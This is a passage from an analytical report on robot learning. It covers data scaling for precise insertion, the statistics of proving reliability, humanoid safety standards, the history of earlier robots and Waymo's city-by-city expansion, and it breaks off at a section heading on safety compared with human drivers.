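Narrowing the gap from 10 mm to 7 mm multiplies the demonstrations needed by about five, while narrowing it from 5 mm to 4 mm multiplies them by more than ninety. The training sets held only hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, so the bottom rows, including the figure of 29 million, are extrapolated far beyond the data. They are useful only for showing how steep the curve is.

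#### Lowering the limit

The limit c depends on the whole set-up, including the cameras and the demonstrations, so engineers can lower it. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. The remaining camera was fixed in place and produced images 256 pixels wide. If such an image covers a metre of table, each pixel is about 4 mm across, so smaller errors are hard for the policy to detect and correct.

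Clearer demonstrations also helped. The script that generated the original ones made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole before pushing the peg in. Nearly the same camera image could therefore precede either another correction or the push, and a policy with little memory of its past actions can't distinguish the two cases. The team wrote a second script that pushed the peg straight in. It failed about half the time at a 5 mm gap, compared with about 2% for the first script, but the team trained only on its successes, and c fell to 1.27 mm. If m and n stayed the same, that would cut the requirement at 4 mm from 29 million demonstrations to about 250,000, a much bigger gain than any company could hope for from collecting data faster.

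The team reached the lowest limit, 1.00 mm, by making the job more uniform: they varied only where the objects started, and no longer their angles and sizes or the position of the hole. That fits Beard's view, since a factory that always presents the same part in the same way gets precision that would otherwise take a lot of data. But a better camera or way of recording demonstrations can improve many jobs at once, so the precision law only partly supports going one application at a time.

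#### How far the result reaches

Xu and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, which only approximates the forces between a peg and the edge of a hole. They also tested only robots that copy demonstrations. A robot that practises the insertion through reinforcement learning, or one that starts from a large pretrained model, might need far less data. Each point on their graphs comes from a single training run, scored by averaging its three best results, which overstates the policy's performance. They estimated the limit for the peg task by fitting a curve to results at five gap sizes, and other formulas would probably fit those five points about as well.

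The general pattern is more believable than the exact formula, because β shrank steadily in all three tasks as the required precision rose. Network size also mattered in the ball task, where more data predictably improved a larger network but didn't reliably help a small one.

Even the best limit, 1 mm, is too coarse for much assembly work. Engineers have achieved tighter fits for decades without demonstrations by programming an arm to give way slightly when the peg touches the edge of the hole, so that the peg slides into place. A company can combine this control with a learned policy, as Goldberg recommends, but somebody then has to set it up for the job.

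### How many attempts show that a robot is reliable

Suppose that a robot fails each attempt with probability p, independently of the others. It gets through n attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, where n is now the number of attempts. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

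This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. Generalist published videos of GEN-1 doing several tasks many times in a row, which the rule translates as follows:

| Task | Run without intervention | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% |
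| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |

These runs are long by the standards of robot learning, but the 200-box run is too short to rule out a 1.5% failure rate. At that rate, a robot folding 300 boxes an hour would spoil four or five every hour. Generalist also counts attempts without human intervention, which isn't quite the same as counting successes, because a robot can fold a shirt badly without anyone stepping in.

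#### Runs chosen afterwards

The bound holds only if the testers decide in advance which attempts to count. A robot that fails on 2% of boxes has less than a 2% chance of folding the next 200 without a mistake. But if its makers keep it folding until it completes 200 in a row, it will need about 2,800 boxes on average. At 12 seconds a box, they could film such a run in a little over nine hours on average, even though the robot's failure rate is above the supposed upper bound of 1.5%.

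Generalist doesn't state how it chose its runs, so its bounds may be too optimistic. Even so, the block run is good evidence of a failure rate well below 1% on that task, under the conditions in the video. A robot that fails 1% of the time would have to pack billions of blocks, on average, before it managed 1,800 in a row.

#### What a customer would have to test

A customer who wants evidence that a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Evidence of 99.99% success requires about 30,000. For a 12-second box fold, 3,000 attempts take ten hours. For a ten-minute task like those Skild gives its S1 model, they take 500 hours, or about three weeks of nonstop running, plus the time to reset the scene after each attempt.

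The robot also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it only meets the target, failing an average of once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure. If it fails once in 10,000, the chance is 74%. If the customer allows one failure, the test must run to about 4,700 attempts to support the same claim.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the future job. Folding two hundred boxes from one pallet in one afternoon is poor evidence of how a robot will handle a new supplier's damper cardboard. Retraining a network can also change its movements in jobs that already worked, so a developer that releases a better model every few months has to repeat some of the tests or risk relying on the old results. Faster progress on the shared model could therefore mean more validation work for existing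 customers.

Validating a robot costs much less when its mistakes do little harm. A laundry service like Weave's can learn the failure rate from paid work, because its staff correct the bad folds. A company can't do this with a robot that handles glass vials of medicine. In jobs like laundry, most of the testing can happen during the first weeks of useful service, so scaling could bring robots into many of these jobs quickly.

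### Why steady gains can look sudden

Small improvements in the reliability of each step can take a long task from mostly failing to nearly always succeeding. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, the robot completes the whole task 36% of the time at 95% reliability per step, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%.

The number of people needed to look after the robots can change just as sharply. Suppose that each robot folds 300 boxes an hour and that a person needs two minutes to clear up after a failure. At 90% success, each robot causes 30 failures an hour, which take an hour to clear up, so every robot needs its own attendant and saves no labour. At 99%, one attendant could in principle keep up with ten robots, and at 99.9% with a hundred. The factory's labour costs would drop abruptly even if the robot had improved gradually. However, the reliability needed for this drop differs between jobs,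 depending on how fast the robot works and how long a failure takes to fix, so steady progress wouldn't necessarily cut labour costs in many jobs at once.

Recovering from errors can greatly improve a robot's chance of finishing a long task. If a robot slips on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five slips, only 1% of steps fail for good. Its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%, even though it slips just as often. Generalist describes GEN-1 recovering this way when a washer slipped in the gripper while the robot was sorting car parts into kits. The robot might put the washer down and grip it again, push it partway into its slot to get a better hold, or use the other hand. The company says these movements were well outside the training data and that improvisation makes general models more reliable.

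Recovery works only if the robot notices the error and can undo it, which is possible with a dropped washer but not with a broken glass. Recovery also takes time, and on a production line, taking too long may count as a failure.

Improvisation makes validation harder too. An engineer can check a fixed path once and know where the arm will go, but a robot that improvises a new grip will sometimes make movements that nobody has tested. In a closed cell, such a movement may only waste a few washers, but it could injure someone working beside the robot.

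### Robots near people

Safety engineers need much lower failure rates than a few unbroken hours of folding can demonstrate. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety functions of Digit, a two-legged humanoid for warehouses and factories, meet "performance level d". Under ISO 13849, the machinery standard that defines these levels, that means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through observation alone would take three million hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running.

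So engineers rely mostly on design. They add a separate, much simpler system that can stop the machine whatever the main program is doing, and they estimate the safety system's failure rate from its components and backups. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how developing such a system for Digit took several generations. The third generation still had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard. Later versions carried a dedicated safety computer on board and could make a controlled stop, in which the motors stay powered until the robot is at rest.

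Agility still considered this insufficient to protect people nearby, and every Digit it had deployed worked behind physical barriers. Balance is a large part of the difficulty. Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, but a balancing robot falls when it loses power, possibly onto the person who switched it off. The latest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

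Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility designed Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work close to people. Sensors and AI software look for people, and the robot can walk around them, stop or sit down. If someone comes too close, a separate safety controller triggers the response. Agility expects to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027 and to put the robot on general sale by the end of that year. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, chief technology officer Pras Velagapudi describes the robot's computing hardware as part of a safety case that the company is still building. Working without barriers is still a design goal, and there are no public results for it yet.

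Removing the barriers also brings a neural network into the safety system. A fence protects people whether or not the robot recognises them, but without one, their safety depends on software that must detect people who are crouching, half hidden behind a pallet or wearing unusual clothes. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing safety frameworks assume deterministic machines in controlled surroundings and don't fit robots that make their own decisions in changing ones. Agility's approach is to measure how often its models fail and why, detect failures as they happen, and monitor working robots for drifts in performance. NVIDIA, which supplies the safety computer, lists three sets of standards and guidance that the two companies will check Digit's software against before an outside body certifies it.

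#### A standard still in draft

No existing international standard fully covers a robot like Digit. According to a notice of the new project from BSI, Britain's national standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

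Work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in May 2025 with a target date of about May 2028. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, calls that schedule fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. In September 2026 the draft was still in committee, and 89 member countries had yet to vote on it.

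Humanoids can work in factories without the missing standard. ISO standards are voluntary, and Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that Digit had passed a field inspection recognised by OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator. But Franklin points out that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification. Until the standard is ready, each manufacturer has to persuade cautious customers with its own safety case, and customers have no common way to compare those cases.

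### Whether evidence from one job counts towards another

If every job needed a complete set of tests, validation alone could keep robots spreading one application at a time, even if new tasks needed no training data. But some of this work may be reusable, because ISO has split the draft standard into Part 1, which covers the robot itself, and a later Part 2, which will cover its integration into particular applications. A manufacturer could show once that its robot stops properly and reliably detects people, then use that evidence with every customer.

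The rest depends on the job. A robot that is safe with a bin of T-shirts may not be safe with a tray of knives, and a different gripper can pinch in different places. Even Part 1 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and it doesn't cover the special hazards of freezers, explosive dust or loads such as acid and molten metal. Agility expects the evidence from its factories to help it move into hospitals, shops and eventually homes, but expects to need considerably more evidence wherever the public is present.

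Reliability data is harder to transfer between jobs than evidence about a stop button. Suppose one model completes 300 attempts at each of ten jobs without a failure. Pooling the 3,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but only for the average across the ten jobs. That figure could mislead a customer who needs just one of them, because that job could still have a failure rate of 1%. A robot with that failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure.

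An eleventh job adds another uncertainty because the model has no track record on it. To predict how the model will do, a developer has to treat each job as a single trial. If ten varied jobs have all met their reliability targets, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar jobs that would miss them. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 jobs, all meeting their targets. Handling a million more boxes would not lower it, because they would all belong to one job.

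Generalist's 99% success rates cover three tasks. Even if the company had picked them at random and measured each rate perfectly, up to 63% of comparable tasks could fall short of 99%, at 95% confidence. If Skild's 60 or so customers each used its robots for a different job and every one of them met its target, the same calculation would put the share of comparable jobs that miss their targets at no more than about 5%. That would be strong evidence that a general model can be trusted with a new job before anyone has thoroughly tested it on that job, at least for jobs like those Skild agrees to take on.

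## The record of earlier robots

Companies have used robots for paid work since 1961, decades before robots could learn from data. Their history shows how long a working machine took to spread and whether success at one job made the next easier. Most of this history supports the view that robotics advances one application at a time, but walking robots are a serious exception.

### Factory arms

In 1956 George Devol, who held a patent on a programmable arm, met the engineer Joseph Engelberger. Together they founded Unimation, the first robot company. *The history of the industrial robot* (Wallén, 2008) reports that Devol wasn't sure what his invention was for, so the founders visited 15 car factories and about 20 other businesses to find out. General Motors installed the first arm in 1961 to tend a die-casting machine. Unimation spent $65,000 building it and sold it for $18,000 to win a customer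 it could show to others.

The arm couldn't sense its surroundings, but it succeeded because the casting machine presented every part in the same place and few people wanted to handle hot metal all day. General Motors ordered 66 more robots in 1964 (Lagerberg and Jonson, 2016, *The life and times of the electrical industrial robot*). Even so, Unimation made no profit until 1975. Sales then grew by more than 30% a year, helped by cheap microprocessors, rising oil prices and foreign competition.

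| Year | Industrial robots in operation | Average growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 3,000 | |
| 2005 | about 923,000 | 20% a year |
| 2024 | about 4,664,000 | 9% a year |

The first two figures come from Wallén and the last from Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics. Countries have counted robots differently, so the growth rates are approximate. There is no obvious leap, but growth of 20% a year for three decades is fast. Manufacturers took about fifty years to sell their first 2.3 million robots, a total that Control Design's *Industrial Robots* (2012) attributes to the federation's president, but only a little over four years to sell the latest 2.3 million.

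New kinds of work often required a new kind of arm. The Norwegian wheelbarrow maker Trallfa wanted a robot for spray painting, but a Unimation arm would have cost 600,000 crowns. Trallfa set out to build its own for under 15,000 and had one by 1967. Arc welding needed motors and controls that could follow a path accurately, and assembly needed faster, more precise arms. General Motors found that nearly all the parts in a car weighed 2.5 kg or less, so the big hydraulic machines were wrong for assembling cars.

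The idea of a reprogrammable arm carried over from one use to the next, and so did buyers' confidence. The Computer History Museum's *Putting Robots to Work* credits General Motors' early success with encouraging other uses. But each customer had to pay for a workcell, meaning the arm plus the fixtures, conveyors and programming around it. Wallén explains that designing one often cost more than employing a worker, except for simple jobs such as spot welding, spray painting and stacking pallets. In the early 1980s, industrialists and politicians expected factories with almost no workers, but interest had faded by the end of the decade.

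This is still partly true. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery accounted for 63% of the 542,076 robots installed in 2024. Müller writes that only a small share of companies use robots, and that the bottleneck is quite often system integrators, the firms that fit a robot to a customer's job.

### Vacuum cleaners and warehouses

iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 and says it had sold more than 50 million home robots by 2024. The first models had no map of the room. They drove until they bumped into something, turned, and crossed the floor often enough to clean most of it. This was enough because floors are flat and a missed patch does no harm.

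iRobot had a harder time selling robots for other chores. Its robots for mopping, which resembles vacuuming, did well enough, but its gutter-cleaning robot never found a comparable market. The company announced a lawn mower in 2019 and shelved it the following year. Its customers, factories and years of experience with small wheeled robots helped much less with chores other than cleaning floors.

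Warehouses offer a cleaner comparison, because one company tried to automate two neighbouring jobs in the same buildings. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose flat, wheeled robots slide under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker. The robots follow markers on the floor in an area closed to people. By 2023 Amazon had more than 750,000 robots, most of them for moving goods around.

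The worker still had to pick the right item off the shelf. In 2015 Amazon held a contest for robots that could do this, and the winning team's machine picked ten of its twelve items in twenty minutes. A person can pick several hundred in an hour. Seven years later, in November 2022, Amazon announced Sparrow, its first warehouse robot able to handle individual products.

A lack of money or demand is unlikely to explain the ten years between Amazon's purchase of Kiva and its announcement of Sparrow. Kiva's designers made transport easy by having the robots carry shelves and never touch a product, so their success contributed almost nothing to grasping. For the same reason, the gap is only weak evidence against robot foundation models. A model trained on a thousand handling jobs might learn how to pick up a bottle of shampoo, but carrying shelves produces no data about that.

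### Google's Everyday Robots

Everyday Robots, the project at X that sorted office waste, set out to build one machine that could learn many jobs. In 2019 X reported that its robots had cut the share of misplaced waste in its office from 20% to under 5%. The next step was to apply what the robots had learned to a different task without rebuilding them or writing much new code, which X warned "could prove to be impossible".

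Two years later the project had more than 100 prototypes, and the same type of robot could sort waste, wipe café tables and open doors. In *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab*, the project's head, Brøndmo (2021), saw early signs of transfer, since the team had reused the algorithms and lessons from door opening to teach robots to push in chairs. He doesn't say how much time this saved, but learning had become faster. In 2016, without simulation, a robot needed the equivalent of four months to learn a simple grasp that worked 75% of the time. By 2021 a robot could learn to open doors with a 90% success rate after less than a day of real-world practice.

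The project's waste-sorting robots also received a much more thorough test. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes two years of work and 9,527 hours of robot experience. Twenty robots practised in "robot classrooms" while 23 served 30 waste stations in three office buildings. In nine difficult test scenes, the final policy sorted 84% of the misplaced objects. When the team set up a matching scene in the classrooms and in each office building, the robots did as well in the offices as in the classrooms, succeeding about 93% of the time.

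During the quiet months of the pandemic, the robots removed about half of the misplaced waste by weight. This fell to 39% after office workers returned in 2022, because the bins then held torn wrappers, spilled liquids and packaging too large to grip. The early figures are rough, since the quieter deployments involved only 66 visits to waste stations, compared with 277 in the busier one. But the drop is what we would expect from Beard's gradient of variability.

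Google closed the project in early 2023, after seven years. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* reports that some researchers at the company wanted to combine learning with programmed instructions, while others, including co-founder Larry Page, wanted robots to learn tasks from start to finish. Brøndmo has since concluded that the second approach would take many thousands, perhaps millions, of robots working in the real world to get beyond narrow, well-defined tasks.

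Five months after the closure, Google announced RT-2. The 13 robots that Google's staff had steered through the test kitchens were Everyday Robots machines. According to X's *Everyday Robots*, the hardware and insights continue to support research at Google DeepMind. Also in 2023, Google, Berkeley and 32 other laboratories pooled their robot data in the RT-X project, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Global Project to Make a General Robotic Brain*. Physical Intelligence lists the resulting Open X-Embodiment dataset among the training data for π0. The company's co-founders Hausman and Levine had also worked on the waste-sorting paper.

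The project contributed to the general models that came later, mainly through its machines, its people and the kitchen recordings. The years of waste sorting contributed less directly, because RT-2 learned from people's demonstrations. But one result from the waste sorting also suggested that training on general data helps robots. The robots used a vision network that had first trained on ordinary photographs to mark which objects were in the wrong bin. Without those marks, the robots sorted only 59% of the objects.

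RT-2's results also suggest that Brøndmo's estimate was too high, at least for basic generalisation, because the model handled new objects after training on data from 13 robots. He could still be right about dependable work in a busy office.

### Walking robots

The best historical evidence for sudden progress comes from robots with legs. Before 2019, skilled engineers could spend months designing and tuning the software for each new robot, or even for each new movement. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced most of this work with reinforcement learning in simulation. Their robot, ANYmal, has four legs, 12 motorised joints and the size of a medium dog. The method had four steps:

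1. The team measured the robot's physical properties and estimated how uncertain the measurements were.
2. They recorded how the real motors responded to commands, and trained a small network to predict the force each motor would produce.
3. They put this network into a physics simulator, where a policy learned to walk by trial and error, earning a higher score the better it followed commands about speed and direction.
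4. They copied the finished policy onto the real robot.

The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no training session took more than eleven hours on a personal computer. The real ANYmal then ran 25% faster than its previous record and learned to get up after a fall, which the team believed no four-legged robot of similar complexity had done before. It also followed commands more accurately and used less power than it did with the best hand-designed software.

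#### From simulation to reality

Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. It includes errors in the simulator's physics and differences between simulated and real sensor readings. A policy trained only in a simulator can come to rely on those errors, causing the robot to fall over on a real floor.

Engineers have two main remedies. They can make the simulator more accurate, as Hwangbo and colleagues did with their motor network, or they can randomly vary properties such as friction, weight and sensor noise from one practice run to the next. A policy that works in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds has a good chance of working in the real one. But it also tends to become cautious, because it has to handle simulated conditions that it will never meet in reality, so engineers usually combine the two methods.

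For ANYmal, the remaining gap between the simulator and the real robot was small. When the team commanded a running speed, the real robot's average speed was off by 2.2%, 1.1 percentage points more than in the simulator.

#### How the method spread

Other laboratories quickly built on this work. "Learning to walk in minutes", cited in *Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild* (2023), cut training time by simulating thousands of robots in parallel on a single graphics processor. Another paper, on "rapid motor adaptation", trained a network to detect from a robot's last few movements whether the ground was slippery or the load heavy. By 2022, researchers had adapted that technique from four-legged robots to two-legged ones. *CTS* (2024) also cites work on parkour with four-legged robots. Deepak Pathak, who now runs Skild AI, co-wrote several of these papers.

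Within about five years, one method had spread to many machines and made all of them much better at walking. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that robots only improve one application at a time. Adding a new gait or a new robot had taken months of expert tuning, and now took hours of computation plus some measurements.

Hwangbo and colleagues still trained a separate network for each skill. They used the same code to teach the robot to follow commands, sprint and get up, with a different description of the goal for each. Other laboratories adopted the training method, whereas Physical Intelligence and Generalist hope to distribute a trained model. The method was also for a single kind of skill, so a robot that could hike up a hill was no closer to opening a door.

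#### Why handling objects was harder

A simulation of walking mainly needs to model the robot accurately, and the robot is the same everywhere. ANYmal's rigid legs and good bearings behave much as textbook mechanics predicts. Its motors don't, but engineers could measure them once and reuse the result on every surface. A robot that sorts waste, by contrast, meets new objects every day, each with its own shape, weight and friction. Herzog and colleagues single out crisp packets, which crumple in ways that are hard to simulate. They also point out that a team can only prepare a simulator for situations it can describe in advance.

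Walking also needs less perception than waste sorting. ANYmal's policy relied on data about the robot's own movements, without camera images, and its calculations took 25 millionths of a second. Waste sorting depends on vision, so Herzog and colleagues needed another network to make simulated images look realistic.

Walking also tolerates more error than grasping. A robot whose foot lands a centimetre off can correct the error with its next step, but a gripper that misses by as much may knock over the cup it is reaching for.

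These differences hurt performance in the waste-sorting experiments. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the objects in the real test, compared with 84% after training on real experience as well. When the simulated training started from a poor initial policy, the figure was just 46%. These results can be compared only roughly with ANYmal's speed error, because they measure different things. Simulation alone was nearly enough for walking, but in waste sorting it led to about twice as many failures as training that included real data, even though Everyday Robots had plenty of simulated practice, with 240 million runs in 2022.

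Some researchers combined a learned policy for a robot's legs with conventional, model-based control of its arm, as one title in the references of *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) shows. That paper deals with the gap between simulation and reality that remains when a legged robot also has to handle objects.

### OpenAI's cube-solving hand

In October 2019, nine months after the ANYmal paper, OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. The team had trained the policy entirely in simulation. They began with a single simulated cube and widened the range of sizes, weights and friction each time the policy mastered the current range. The real hand kept working when the researchers tied two of its fingers together or put a rubber glove on it.

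Conventional software worked out which faces to turn, and the network only had to turn them without dropping the cube. According to OpenAI, the hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns and in 20% when it needed 26, the hardest case. It relied on sensors in the cube to track the position of each face. Still, most people find it difficult to turn a cube's faces with the fingers of one hand, and nobody had taught a robot to do anything similar this way.

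Many people saw the result as a step towards general dexterity, and OpenAI had some grounds for hope because the same hand had learned to rotate a plain block the year before. But the cube took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, 130 times as much as the block, which took about 100. ANYmal's longest training session, which taught the robot dog to stand up, lasted eleven hours at a thousand times real speed, so it can't have covered more than about 15 months. The cube took roughly ten thousand times as much practice as that.

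OpenAI's robot hand had practiced with only one cube. This did not prepare it to use scissors or do up a button, and each new object would have needed its own simulation and probably its own enormous training run. OpenAI had closed its first robotics team by 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the work, said that a lack of data had held the team back.

The hand and the walking robots used much the same method in the same year. An observer in late 2019 would probably have been more impressed by the hand and wrongly judged it the more promising of the two. They differed in how easily the method could be applied to the next machine or object, which a video of either did not show.

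### How far the past is a guide

Factory arms, vacuum cleaners and warehouse robots each succeeded at jobs that people had made uniform or that already tolerated mistakes. Few of their skills carried over to different work. The next twenty years may not follow this pattern, even though the record suggests it.

The trouble is that both camps would have expected this record. The scaling-leap view holds that robots stay narrow until someone trains a large model on broad data, and nobody had done so for robots before RT-2. In terms of Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio

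P(record | application by application) / P(record | scaling leap)

If sixty years of narrow robots were almost certain under both views, the record hardly changes the odds between them. It does count against older predictions of a leap, such as those of the early 1980s, and it is a reason to be wary of enthusiasts in general. But it can't rule out a leap by a method that didn't exist for most of that time.

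Language software is the obvious example of a field that changed course. Until the late 2010s, it too progressed one application at a time. Separate teams built programs to translate, answer questions or judge whether a film review was favourable, and each program needed its own labelled examples. Anyone extrapolating from that record in 2017 would have predicted more specialised programs.

General language models at first trailed the best specialised ones. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored 71.8 when given a few examples of each task. An older model fine-tuned for the tests scored 69.0, and the best specialised system scored 89.0. A company that needed one of those tasks done well that year would have been right to buy the specialist. Later general models overtook the specialists at most such tasks. Physical Intelligence attributes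 this to the breadth of their training, and its π0.7 robot model has matched some of the company's own specialists.

The history of language models is good evidence that a long run of narrow progress can end within a few years. It is weaker evidence that robotics will do the same, because language models had ready-made training text and users who already owned computers.

Robot foundation models would also face different competition than language models did. A general language model replaced a specialised translator by doing the same job better, but a factory arm on a fixed script already does its job almost perfectly. Four of the first five electric arms that a small Swedish firm bought from ASEA, now part of ABB, in the 1970s were still polishing steel tubes in 2016, and a neural network is unlikely to improve on them much. General models would have to prove useful in work that scripted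 arms never took over, where their cost would be compared with a person's wages and where Wallén found that the engineering cost too much.

A robot that needs no task-specific programming removes part of the cost of a workcell, but the customer still has to pay for the rest and find an integrator with time to do the work. Unimation took 14 years to make a profit from a machine that worked from the start, so even a sudden jump in capability could take a decade to show up in the number of robots in use. The three years without mass adoption since RT-2 are therefore weak evidence against the view that scaling will bring sudden leaps.

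## Self-driving cars as a test case

Self-driving cars are robots built for one task, and companies have probably spent more money and collected more data on that task than on any other in robotics. California has also required companies to report crashes since 2014. Driving therefore gives some idea of what happens when a learned system has the data that other robots lack. Beard uses it as his model for robots in general because developers have expanded where their cars drive one city and one kind of road at a time. The 2026 figures fit this pattern less well than earlier figures do.

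### From desert races to paid rides

In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. None finished the course of about 140 miles, and the best got less than eight miles. Five vehicles completed a similar course a year later, and six finished a third contest in 2007, held in traffic on mock city streets. Google hired some of the leading competitors and started its own project in 2009.

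Companies soon promised more than their cars could do. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Other companies gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

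Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, sixteen years after the first desert race. Over the next four years it added only three cities: San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, with a limited service, in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

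### Five cities, then fifteen

| Year | Cities with public service | Fleet | Rides per week | Driverless miles so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | — | — | — |
| 2022 | 2 | — | — | — |
| 2023 | 3 | — | 10,000 (May) | 7.1 million (December) |
| 2024 | 4 | about 600 in the two main cities | 50,000 (May) | 22.2 million (June) |
| 2025 | 5 | — | 250,000 (April) | 170.7 million (December) |
| 2026 | 15 (November) | over 4,000 (September) | over 500,000 | 271.3 million (June) |

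The ride figures come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The Verge Today gives the earlier fleet size and the mileage for 2023 and 2024, and Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026) gives the mileage for 2025. The current fleet size comes from Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Launches Paid Autonomous Ride Service in Three Cities* (2026), and the latest city count from the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Sources date some launches differently, depending on whether they count a limited service. For example, the Los Angeles Times dates the Los Angeles launch to 2024.

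Waymo's expansion is accelerating, measured by number of cities. Between its Phoenix launch in 2020 and its Atlanta launch in 2025, it added four cities, a little less than one a year. In 2026 it opened ten in about ten months.

Growth in rides has slowed over the same period. Weekly rides rose fivefold between May 2023 and May 2024, and fivefold again by April 2025, but have only roughly doubled since. eWeek extrapolated from the earlier growth and thought Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026. Waymo's own target was a million by the end of 2026, according to Electrek. In early December, press reports still used the figure of "more than 500,000" that Waymo had announced months before, so the true number may be higher.

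California's regulator publishes more precise data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. If the national weekly total was near 500,000, California accounted for about 70% of it, and the new cities in other states contributed little.

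Waymo's cars also drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Nearly half of all miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new areas.

### What a new city requires

Nashville shows the usual sequence:

1. Waymo began testing there in March 2025, according to TTNews' *Lyft, Waymo to Offer Driverless Rides in Nashville in 2026*. TechYes describes the first stage as a "road trip", in which people drive the cars manually to collect data on local weather and driving habits.
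2. In February 2026 Waymo removed the person behind the wheel, as NTD's *Waymo Goes Fully Autonomous in Nashville* (2026) reports.
3. On 7 April the first members of the public could ride, according to Panzer (2026), in *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville*. Waymo invited them gradually from a waiting list and began with an area of 60 square miles.
4. In late June Waymo (2026) opened the service to everyone.

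The first public rides came 13 months after testing began. Phoenix had taken eleven years from the start of Google's project, so most of what Waymo developed for its first city evidently carried over to later ones. Nobody outside the company knows how much each launch costs.

The stage between the first driverless trips and the first public riders has not become shorter. It took about eight weeks in Nashville, and about as long in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in the summer of 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. Waymo sped up mainly by preparing several cities at once. The waiting-list stage does seem to be shrinking, from more than five months in Dallas to 11 weeks in Nashville and six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. But San Antonio, which already had public riders in July, opened to everyone only in October, on the same day as San Diego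 and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

Even with a model that drove perfectly, a robotaxi company would still need a depot, chargers and a permit, and permission depends on the place. California's regulator approved an area covering 18 counties in a single decision in August 2026, although Waymo said it would move into the area gradually. Some San Diego officials objected to the cars and asked the state for more control over where the cars could operate. Particle.news' *Waymo to Launch Robotaxis in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit* reports that Nevada and Michigan required their own approvals and describes supervised mapping drives as the first step in Detroit.

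#### Freeways and snow

New driving conditions have delayed Waymo longer than new cities have. The company offered its first public freeway rides in November 2025, as California Insider's *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona* reports, five years after opening in Phoenix. It then stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Even after succeeding in one city, Waymo still has to test on freeways in the next. It had been carrying public riders in Dallas for about six months when it announced driverless freeway tests there, the last step before it could offer freeway rides.

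Snow covers lane markings and makes braking less predictable. Waymo has tested in Detroit and in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, according to Stocktwits' *Waymo To Launch Robotaxi Services In San Diego, Las Vegas, Detroit*. Waymo announced the three launches in November 2025, and a year later only Detroit, the one city of the three with severe winters, hadn't opened. Denver opened in September 2026, so the first winter there should show how well the service handles snow.

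### Safety compared with human drivers

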